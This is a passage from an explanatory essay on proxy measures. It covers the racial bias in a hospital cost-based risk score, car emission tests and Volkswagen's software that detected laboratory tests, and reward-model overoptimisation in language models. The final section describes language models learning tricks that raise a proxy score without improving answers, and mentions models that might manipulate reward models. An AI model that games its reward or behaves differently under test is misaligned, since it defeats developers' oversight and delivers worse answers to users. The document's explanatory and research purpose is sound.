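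In the hospital's data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Health researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same need. The designers should therefore have realized that cost would understate Black patients' need, though they could easily have missed the disparity in the average costs.

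| Average per patient per year | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Medical costs | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients cost 12 percent more, which might suggest that they had no trouble getting care. But they had 58 percent more chronic conditions.

In the restaurant example, the proxy's error was independent of food quality, so the longest queue was still the best choice. Here the error depends on the patient's race. A Black patient can have a lower score than a white patient and still be sicker, and averaging over more patients doesn't correct this.

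### When more information makes the ranking worse

Suppose each illness costs $2,000 a year to treat fully. Half of the patients live beside a clinic and get all the treatment they need. The other half live two bus rides away and get three-quarters of it. A patient with three illnesses who lives near the clinic costs $6,000 a year, and so does a patient with four who lives far away. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score.

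A model given only the number of illnesses would rank patients by need more accurately. It would predict the average cost of $1,750 per illness for everyone, so it would put the patient with four illnesses first. If the developer then added last year's bills, the model would lower the scores of patients who cost less than their illnesses suggest. Its cost predictions would become more accurate, but its ranking by need would become less accurate. This could happen even if the data didn't include race or address.

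Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when a developer should leave an input out of a model. Roughly, an input does harm if, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, it is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the goal, or the reverse. Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, a model trained on arrests will wrongly predict more future crime for people who live there.

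The researchers also tested the idea on synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's group had released, which imitates the hospital's records. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The researchers could check this because the data included patients' later health, but a developer who has only the proxy must rely on assumptions about how the records came about.

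### Three labels compared

Changing the label is a more direct remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. Each had a different label: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

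| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If a hospital selected patients by their predicted chronic conditions instead of their predicted total costs, the selected patients would account for about a quarter less of all spending but 41 percent more of all chronic conditions. The share of Black patients in the selected group would nearly double.

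The manufacturer had a reasonable argument for predicting costs, since the programmes are partly meant to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about money should therefore have preferred to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. Predicting chronic conditions instead would also have identified patients with high avoidable costs almost as well as predicting total costs did.

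Doctors could have corrected the scores, because they decided whether to enrol most of the patients the model flagged. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

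The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

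This is good evidence that the label caused most of the error, since little else changed. However, the researchers judged the new label by chronic conditions, which its health component presumably reflected, so some improvement was likely. They also tested it only on existing records, so nobody followed the newly selected patients to see whether the programme made them healthier.

### Whether cost measures need

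Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept it is named for. Validity differs from reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) mentions a respected New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so the score was clearly unreliable. A steadier score would have been more reliable, but it could still have measured something other than the teacher's effectiveness.

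Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity and apply several of them to the cost model.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, sicker people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the concept and nothing else? | No, cost also reflects access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same concept? | Broadly, but it is too low for Black patients |
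| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up something else? | No, it varies with race among equally sick patients |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Not equally, since health differs by race at the same predicted cost |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know? | Poorly, since Black patients' average score was barely higher despite much more illness |
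| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | People who got less care before are less likely to get extra care |

Convergent validity is easy to test badly. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A model could do very well in that comparison and still be wrong about need in the same way as its competitors. Jacobs and Wallach warn of this problem with models that predict arrests, whose scores probably agree because the models share a faulty proxy.

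For discriminant validity, they point out that only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black. That figure alone is weak evidence, because Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and so were over-represented among those selected. The comparison between equally sick patients is much stronger.

Researchers now ask the same questions about using benchmark scores to measure a language model's ability, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models that grade other models' answers.

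### Objections to a health label

A count of chronic conditions still depends on unequal records, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed a person with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, so doctors have fewer chances to find the disease.

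This objection weakens the proposed remedy more than the finding. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at the same score is probably larger than 4.8 conditions versus 3.8. But a model trained on diagnoses will still give some of them scores that are too low. Blood tests help because they don't depend on a doctor's judgment, although a hospital has results only for people it has tested. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also points out that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong.

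A more basic objection is that need is itself a proxy for benefit. Suppose one patient has a 60 percent chance of going to hospital next year, and the programme would reduce it to 58 percent. Another has a 30 percent chance, which it would reduce to 15 percent. The first patient has the greater need but would benefit less, so a programme that selected patients by a perfect measure of health would still choose the wrong one.

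Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a causal question, which hospitals avoid by assuming that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most. A hospital with more suitable patients than places could test this assumption with a randomised trial, as the heart researchers did with their drugs. It would assign places at random and see which kinds of patients did better in the programme than outside it. This would take time and many patients, and the results might not apply to another programme.

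Even the expected health benefit may leave out something that matters. A doctor might enrol a patient partly because the patient lives alone and has no help managing his medicines. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses this as "omitted payoffs bias", in which people care about factors that the label only partly reflects.

### Later audits and rules

The problem extended beyond one company's model. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) found that models trained on a public, nationally representative survey inherited a similar bias, and that simple statistical corrections reduced it significantly.

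Obermeyer, Mullainathan and others then worked with dozens of health-care organisations, insurers and regulators. Their guide, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), reports that they replicated the original finding in other settings, and that a wrong label was the most common cause of bias they found. It advises organisations to write down what each algorithm should ideally predict, find out what it actually predicts, and compare groups on the ideal target. No automated check can replace the first step, because somebody has to decide what the algorithm is for. The guide's findings rest partly on the group's own consulting work, which outsiders can't easily check.

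Newer tools can help an organisation choose among several candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested one that compares labels using a sample of only 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data. But these tools can only compare the labels they are given. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers still haven't agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

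An article from the think tank Brookings proposes that regulators ask whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. Regulators could check this using the algorithm's scores and patients' outcomes, without seeing the company's code. They would still need a good measure of the ideal target, which can be hard to find, as the diabetes example shows.

American rules address the problem less directly. In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which applied from May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the definition includes risk assessment and eligibility tools. It could well cover a model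 that selects patients for extra care.

The rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. But the cost model's fault was in its label. The model didn't use race, and a hospital would have had to review it only because it used age and sex.

In 2026 HHS took the opposite approach to a related law. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that removes disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. The cost model fits that description closely, since its designers left race out and chose the label that most of their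 industry used. Anyone challenging such a model under Title VI would now probably have to show that its designers or users meant to discriminate.

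## Car emission tests and what manufacturers did to pass them

Car manufacturers, unlike the patients whom the cost model misjudged, try to influence their results. They know in advance how regulators will test a new car, and they have years to design one that does well. Most of them took advantage of loose rules, but Volkswagen also wrote software that detected when a car was being tested.

Regulators want cars to emit less over all the years people drive them, but they have to approve a model before anyone has bought one. They mainly worry about carbon dioxide (CO₂) and nitrogen oxides. CO₂ warms the climate, and a car emits it in proportion to the fuel it burns. Nitrogen oxides harm people's lungs and help form smog. The amount of nitrogen oxides a car emits depends on how its engine burns fuel and how well it cleans its exhaust, so a car can emit little CO₂ but a lot of nitrogen oxides.

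### A drive on rollers

In the official test, a car stands in a laboratory with its wheels on rollers, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, called a driving cycle, shown on a screen. The rollers resist the wheels about as much as air and tyres would on a road. To find the right resistance, the manufacturer lets a car coast on a test track and measures how quickly it slows down. Instruments measure the gases in the exhaust, and technicians divide the grams of each gas by the distance driven.

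CleanTechnica's *European Commission data reveals WLTP standard is deeply flawed* (2024) lists conditions that a laboratory can't fully reproduce, including traffic, landscape, temperature, air conditioning and the driver's habits. Such conditions also make road results hard to compare, since one car may emit more than another because of a headwind. A laboratory puts every car through the same drive on rollers, so technicians can repeat the test and compare the results. This also costs far less than a long road trial of every model.

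The European Environment Agency says the current test is designed both to represent real driving and to produce comparable results. These aims partly conflict. Results are easiest to compare when the rules fix every detail of the drive, but manufacturers then also know which driving conditions won't affect the results.

Europe's old emission test, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. Its urban section dated from 1970. The car took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, which is slower than normal on a real street, and stood still for almost a quarter of the time.

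The rules also left manufacturers some legal leeway. The laboratory could be as warm as 30 °C, which helps a cold engine. The car could start with a full battery, so the engine didn't use fuel to charge it. The manufacturer could test a light version without optional extras, then declare a CO₂ figure up to 4 percent below the measured one. For the coasting test, some manufacturers pumped the tyres hard and taped over the gaps between body panels, which the rules didn't clearly forbid. Each of these lowered the official figure only slightly, but five reductions of 4 percent lower it by 18 percent.

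The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared official figures with fuel use on the road for over a decade. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report that road emissions exceeded the official figure by 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 percent for cars registered in 2016. Their data come from a German website where drivers record their mileage and fuel.

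A steady gap between official and on-road emissions would have done little harm, because regulators could have allowed for it. The official average for new European cars fell by about 30 percent between 2001 and 2016, but if the gap grew from 4 to 37 percent, emissions on the road fell by only about 8 percent (1 − 0.70 × 1.37/1.04).

Some of the growth in the gap between test and road results came from technology that really does save fuel. A system that switches the engine off at red lights saves fuel on the road, but it saves more in a test where the car spends a quarter of its time standing still. Manufacturers had good reason to fit it to every car, though regulators could reasonably expect it to save less on the road than in the test.

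### Volkswagen

In 2013 the ICCT paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. It expected good results because American limits on nitrogen oxides were stricter than European ones, and it hoped to show Europe that clean diesels were possible. The researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them through cities, over hills and along highways.

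The limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times as much. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. But both Volkswagens had passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars to update their software, but the cars still emitted too much on the road. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the software detected when a car was being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it did this using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Steering was a useful signal because nobody steers a car being tested on rollers. When the car's behaviour matched a test, the software ran the exhaust cleaning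 fully. Otherwise, it turned much of the cleaning down. The EPA put the emissions at up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

To clean the exhaust fully, the Jetta's system needed extra fuel to clear the nitrogen oxides it had trapped. The Passat's system needed more urea solution, so owners would have had to refill the tank more often. Buyers notice extra fuel use and refills, but not the nitrogen oxides coming from their own cars.

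Other manufacturers' cars also did poorly on the road. The ICCT reported in 2014 that new diesels emitted on average about seven times the European limit. Many cars cleaned their exhaust fully only within a certain temperature range, which manufacturers said protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a system that worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C. Laboratory tests were never run below 15 °C, but much of Europe is colder than that for most of the year. The court held that the system was a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal use, and that protecting the engine could rarely justify it.

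### Two ways to lower the number

A European manufacturer whose new cars exceed their CO₂ target pays €95 per car sold for every gram per kilometre over the target. If it sells a million cars, each excess gram per kilometre costs it €95 million.

Suppose a manufacturer has two ways to lower its official emissions figure. Better engines cut emissions everywhere, and a cut of a grams costs a² million euros. Preparing for the test cuts emissions only in the laboratory, and a cut of t grams costs t²/4 million euros. The manufacturer needs a total cut of 25 grams, so a + t = 25. It spends least when one more gram costs the same either way, so 2a = t/2, which gives a = 5 and t = 20. The table shows what happens if the regulator or the costs change.

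| Situation | Cut everywhere (g/km) | Cut only in the test (g/km) | Cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 g required in the test | 5 | 20 | 125 |
| 50 g required in the test | 10 | 40 | 500 |
| 25 g required, test-only cuts half as expensive | 2.8 | 22.2 | 69 |
| 25 g required in the test and 15 g on the road | 15 | 10 | 250 |

Doubling the requirement reduces emissions on the road by another 5 grams. But it costs the manufacturer an extra €375 million, and spending €75 million on engines would have achieved the same reduction. If engineers find cheaper tricks for passing the test, the official cut stays at 25 grams while the cut on the road shrinks by almost half.

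The economist George Baker worked out the general rule in 1992. A measure is good for rewarding people if the actions that raise it also raise the goal. Let each unit of action i improve the measure by mᵢ and the goal by gᵢ, and let kᵢ be how quickly its cost per unit rises. In a simple version of his model, a regulator who sets the best possible reward for the measure gets this share of the net benefit of rewarding the goal directly:

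(Σ gᵢmᵢ/kᵢ)² / (Σ gᵢ²/kᵢ × Σ mᵢ²/kᵢ).

For engines, m and g are both 1 and k is 2. For test preparation, m is 1, g is 0 and k is 0.5. The share is 0.5² / (0.5 × 2.5), or 20 percent.

When a measure is badly distorted, the regulator should pay only a little for improvements in it. Suppose each gram cut on the road is worth €20 million to society. If the regulator could pay €20 million per gram cut on the road, the manufacturer would cut 10 grams, at a cost of €100 million and a benefit of €200 million. If the regulator instead pays €20 million per gram cut in the laboratory, the manufacturer still cuts 10 grams on the road, but it spends another €400 million on lowering its test results, so society loses €300 million. The best payment for laboratory cuts is only €4 million per gram, which leaves a net benefit of €20 million.

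Correlation between the measure and the goal doesn't reveal the distortion. Suppose three cars emit 120, 160 and 200 grams on the road and 100, 140 and 180 in the laboratory. The correlation is perfect, because big cars emit more in both places. If every manufacturer then uses tape and hard tyres to take 20 grams off its laboratory figure, the correlation is still perfect, but the cars emit just as much on the road as before. A buyer can still use the figures to choose the cleanest car, but the regulator can't treat the drop as progress.

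### Which extra measure helps

In the last row of the table, the regulator also checks emissions on the road. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 when an extra measure like this is worth using. Suppose someone takes an action a that others can't see, and they already judge her by a measure x. A further measure y is useless if

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x),

meaning that once x is known, y carries no more information about what she did. Otherwise it has some value. This is the informativeness principle. Its formula has the same shape as Prentice's criterion for surrogates in medicine, but it concerns what y reveals about the person's action.

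A road test can distinguish better engines from better preparation for the laboratory test. Repeating the laboratory test reduces random error but can't distinguish them, because both affect the result in the same way. The temperature on the day of the road test is also worth recording. The manufacturer doesn't control it, and it provides no information about the car by itself, but cold may partly explain high emissions on a freezing day.

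Holmström assumed that the extra measure costs nothing. He also assumed that the person being judged dislikes risk, which is why removing luck from her results helps. Under his principle, the extra measure may still deserve little weight, and a very noisy road test should get little.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay people who have several tasks. If engineers can spend an hour on improving fuel economy or on reducing nitrogen oxides, and only fuel economy earns a bonus, an hour on nitrogen oxides costs them money. A bigger bonus draws more time away. To get both jobs done, an employer has to make an extra hour as rewarding on one as on the other. If she can't measure one of the jobs, she may do better to pay a fixed wage and rely on the engineers' professional pride, or to give the two jobs to different people.

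European diesel makers had a reason to save fuel, because fuel use affected taxes and sales, but nobody checked their cars' nitrogen oxide emissions outside the laboratory. Hot combustion with plenty of air saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides. Pressure to save fuel therefore increased these emissions on the road, even at companies that didn't cheat.

### A better cycle and tests on the road

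Starting in 2017, the EU replaced the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The test lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and reaches 131 km/h. The new rules also account for the weight of optional equipment and correct for a battery that runs down during the test.

The new test was more realistic. According to ICCT (2024), the gap for cars registered in 2018 was 32.7 percent for those that had taken the old test and 7.7 percent for those that had taken the new one. But part of this improvement may have been temporary. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from a starting level measured with the new test, so manufacturers benefited from a high starting level. In 2018 the European Commission found that they were declaring CO₂ figures about 4.5 percent higher than they had measured, and the EU changed the rules to use the measured values.

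The gap has since grown, but sources disagree about when. The ICCT's earlier studies found that it rose to 14 percent by 2022. Díaz and her co-authors changed how they converted fuel use into CO₂ and removed outliers, and found a gap of 11 to 12 percent for 2021 to 2023, still rising slightly. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, used fuel-card records and found that the gap shrank until 2022 and has grown since.

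The EU added a test of nitrogen oxide emissions on public roads, which applied to new models from September 2017. A car fitted with portable instruments drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns and countryside and on motorways. The route isn't fixed, so software can't recognise the test from a set pattern of speeds. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less accurate. The EU has since reduced this factor to 1.43 and then 1.1.

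This test has worked well, and diesels approved under it emit much less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier ones. Among other limits, it covers only temperatures from −7 to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, and manufacturers have less reason to clean the exhaust outside those conditions. It also sets no limit on CO₂, so it did nothing to close the gap in fuel use.

### Fuel monitors

Since 2021, new cars with engines have had to carry a device that records all the fuel they use and the distance they drive. Garages read the data during servicing, and some cars send it to the manufacturer wirelessly. The device covers every trip, so there are no test conditions for manufacturers to prepare for.

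Díaz and colleagues analysed the records of 7.8 million cars. The table gives the average gap by year of registration. The figures for petrol and diesel cars include hybrids that drivers can't plug in.

| Type of car | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 17.8% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Diesel | 17.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Petrol plug-in hybrid | 257% | 318% | 387% |
| Diesel plug-in hybrid | 370% | 427% | 736% |

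The 2023 figures are the least certain because the data cover only 13 percent of that year's cars with combustion engines. The researchers weighted each model by its sales; without this, the 2023 gap for petrol and diesel cars together would be 22 to 23 percent instead of 19. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported the Commission's first results, which put the gap for petrol cars from 2021 at 23.7 percent. That figure probably differs from later results because it came from a much smaller batch of cars.

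When the ICCT still relied on drivers' own records, the carmakers' association ACEA called these "not fully representative", as e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports. ACEA pointed out that the monitors were the only official EU source. The objection was fair at the time, but the monitors have now shown a larger gap than the drivers' records did.

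ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) pointed out that monitors are only useful if they are accurate. Manufacturers build the monitors and collect most of the data, though they have to demonstrate the monitors' accuracy when a model is approved and again in production.

So far regulators use the monitors' data only for information, and a manufacturer's CO₂ target still depends on laboratory tests. The Commission has to assess whether it could correct each manufacturer's figures from 2030 if the gap grows. The ICCT wants corrections to start in 2027 and would lower a manufacturer's target by the amount its gap has grown. In the example, cutting 20 grams only in the test would widen the gap by 20 grams, so the target would fall by the same amount and the manufacturer would gain nothing. But a manufacturer's target would also fall if the gap grew for reasons it doesn't control, such as drivers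 going faster when fuel is cheap.

Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent, while their estimated emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Almost all of the reduction on the road came from electric cars. Among cars with combustion engines, official emissions fell by 16 percent and estimated emissions on the road fell by 1 percent.

### The plug-in hybrid assumption

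A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery is empty. Its emissions therefore depend mostly on how often the owner plugs it in. The laboratory measures the car in both modes and combines them:

official CO₂ = U × (CO₂ while using the battery) + (1 − U) × (CO₂ with the battery empty).

U is the utility factor, the share of distance that regulators assume people drive mainly on the battery. For cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the assumed share was around 80 percent and the actual share was close to 20 percent, according to Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, which reports on ICCT research. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues put the actual share at 27 to 31 percent in *Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*.

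A plug-in hybrid might emit nothing on the battery and 150 grams per kilometre on the engine. If U, the assumed share of distance driven on the battery, is 80 percent, the car's official figure is 30 grams. If its owner drives only 20 percent of the distance on the battery, it emits 120 grams, four times as much. A wrong assumption about drivers is enough to explain most of the gap between official and actual emissions, even if the laboratory measures the car perfectly.

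The error has also grown. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams on the road and 24 in the test. The group campaigns for cleaner transport, but the data come from official monitors in 220,000 cars. Ordinary combustion-engine cars averaged 169 grams, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 percent less.

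The assumed share rises with the car's electric range, so a manufacturer can lower its official figure by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not anyone charges it. This is Baker's problem again. In the ICCT's data, the share driven on electricity fell as range increased, which gives no support to the assumption that a longer range leads to more electric driving. This doesn't prove that bigger batteries discourage charging, because people who buy long-range hybrids may differ from other buyers. They may, for example, drive company cars and not pay for their own petrol.

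In 2025 the EU lowered the share of electric driving it assumed for new plug-in hybrid models, and it planned to lower it again. For a car with an electric range of 80 kilometres, the formula gave roughly 85 percent before the 2025 change and 60 percent after it, and would have given about 40 percent after the next change. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, found the 60 percent figure still too optimistic and the 40 percent figure about right. The German carmakers' association VDA argued that tighter rules would make the cars less attractive to buyers.

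In November 2026, a day before the next correction was due, the Commission said it would postpone the correction to 2030 for hybrids with a range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament could still object. The Commission wants to encourage longer ranges and give manufacturers time to invest. Judging by the monitors' data, the delay will mostly reward manufacturers for batteries that drivers don't charge enough.

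### Measures that people will try to game

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, David Manheim discusses what to do when people will try to game the measure they are judged by. Each of his strategies makes gaming harder but also has drawbacks.

Using several measures helps if a trick that improves one doesn't improve the others. If a school's score depends only on reading and arithmetic, even a crude measure of art and science can be worth adding, because otherwise those subjects don't count. But somebody has to check each new measure for loopholes, and having more measures makes it harder for people to know what to work on. Extra measures are also useless if the same trick beats them all. For example, Volkswagen's cars might have passed ten laboratory tests as easily as one, even though they failed when tested on the road.

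Regulators can also randomize part of the test, for example by drawing the cars and routes by lot. Manufacturers then gain less from preparing for one particular test. But the results depend partly on luck, so a manufacturer that draws a hilly route will call the test unfair. And if the weights given to different results are random too, they won't reflect which results matter most.

A secret measure is even harder to game. Soon after the Volkswagen scandal broke, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add new tests but refused to say what they were. This was reasonable because the companies already knew the goal and the legal limit. When people don't know the goal, secret measures make rewards look arbitrary. Secret measures also become known over time, since people can work out what counts by watching who gets rewarded, and an insider may tell them.

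Finally, regulators can choose the measure after manufacturers have acted, so that they can ignore any figure that somebody has obviously manipulated. But they could also choose a measure that favours a company or justifies a decision they had already made, and the late feedback is a serious problem for engineers, who need years to design a car. Manheim therefore suggests fixing the list of measures in advance and leaving only some details, such as the weight each measure gets, to be settled later by someone not directly involved or by a draw whose rules everyone knew beforehand.

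He also recommends an easier step, which is to imagine how people might game a measure before adopting it. If regulators had asked an engineer how a car could recognise a laboratory, the engineer might well have thought of the steering wheel. But if regulators answer every imagined trick with a rule about how to build the car, they may also rule out better ways of making it clean.

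## Language models trained and judged on proxy scores

Volkswagen's engineers had to work out how to beat the emissions test, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn tricks that raise its score without anyone planning them. Its training procedure tries out many answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it tends to find such tricks.

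Developers usually want answers that are helpful, true and safe. People can judge this, but slowly and at some expense, so developers train a second model to predict people's judgments and use its score as a proxy.

### From ratings to a score

A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The second model, called a reward model, gives each answer a score r, and the scores predict the rater's choice:

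P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a rater will prefer A. The chance rises to 73 percent if A scores one point more, and to 88 percent if it scores two points more. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. It can then score any answer almost instantly, including answers unlike those the raters saw. As with the hospital's cost model, much depends on the label, which here is the answer a rater preferred.

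Developers use the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Best-of-n is crude but works well. OpenAI compared it with reinforcement learning on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one.

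To compare levels of optimisation pressure, researchers measure how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. If the starting model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the new one gives it with probability P(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

measured in nats. For example, if a developer discards the worse half of all answers, the remaining ones become twice as likely, and D is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With 64 answers, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers to every question, so developers who want more pressure than this use reinforcement learning.

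### The gold-model experiment

To find out how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before the score stops tracking the goal, researchers need to measure the goal at every stage of optimization, which would require a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its score as the goal. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

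They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Both α and β are positive numbers that depend on the reward model and the method. A larger α makes the gold score climb faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner.

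For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). It returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks when ln d = α/β − 1. The table uses invented values for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per question | Divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
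| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here, picking the best of 64 answers gives almost the largest possible gain, and picking the best of 60,000 loses a third of that gain. The best number of answers is 64 when α is about 3.6 times β, and it is higher for better reward models and lower for worse ones.

Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

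Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same number of nats doesn't represent the same optimization pressure under both methods.

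Regressional failure with normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because under it the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, the reward model may score a rambling answer higher than any answer in those pairs, even though extra length stopped improving answers well before that point.

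One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "a sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored "a tornado" highest, well above the sponge, while the gold model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was "a pothole", which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. The gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgment, so the experiment can't show what happens when raters' choices differ from what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

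### How much pressure the ratings can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

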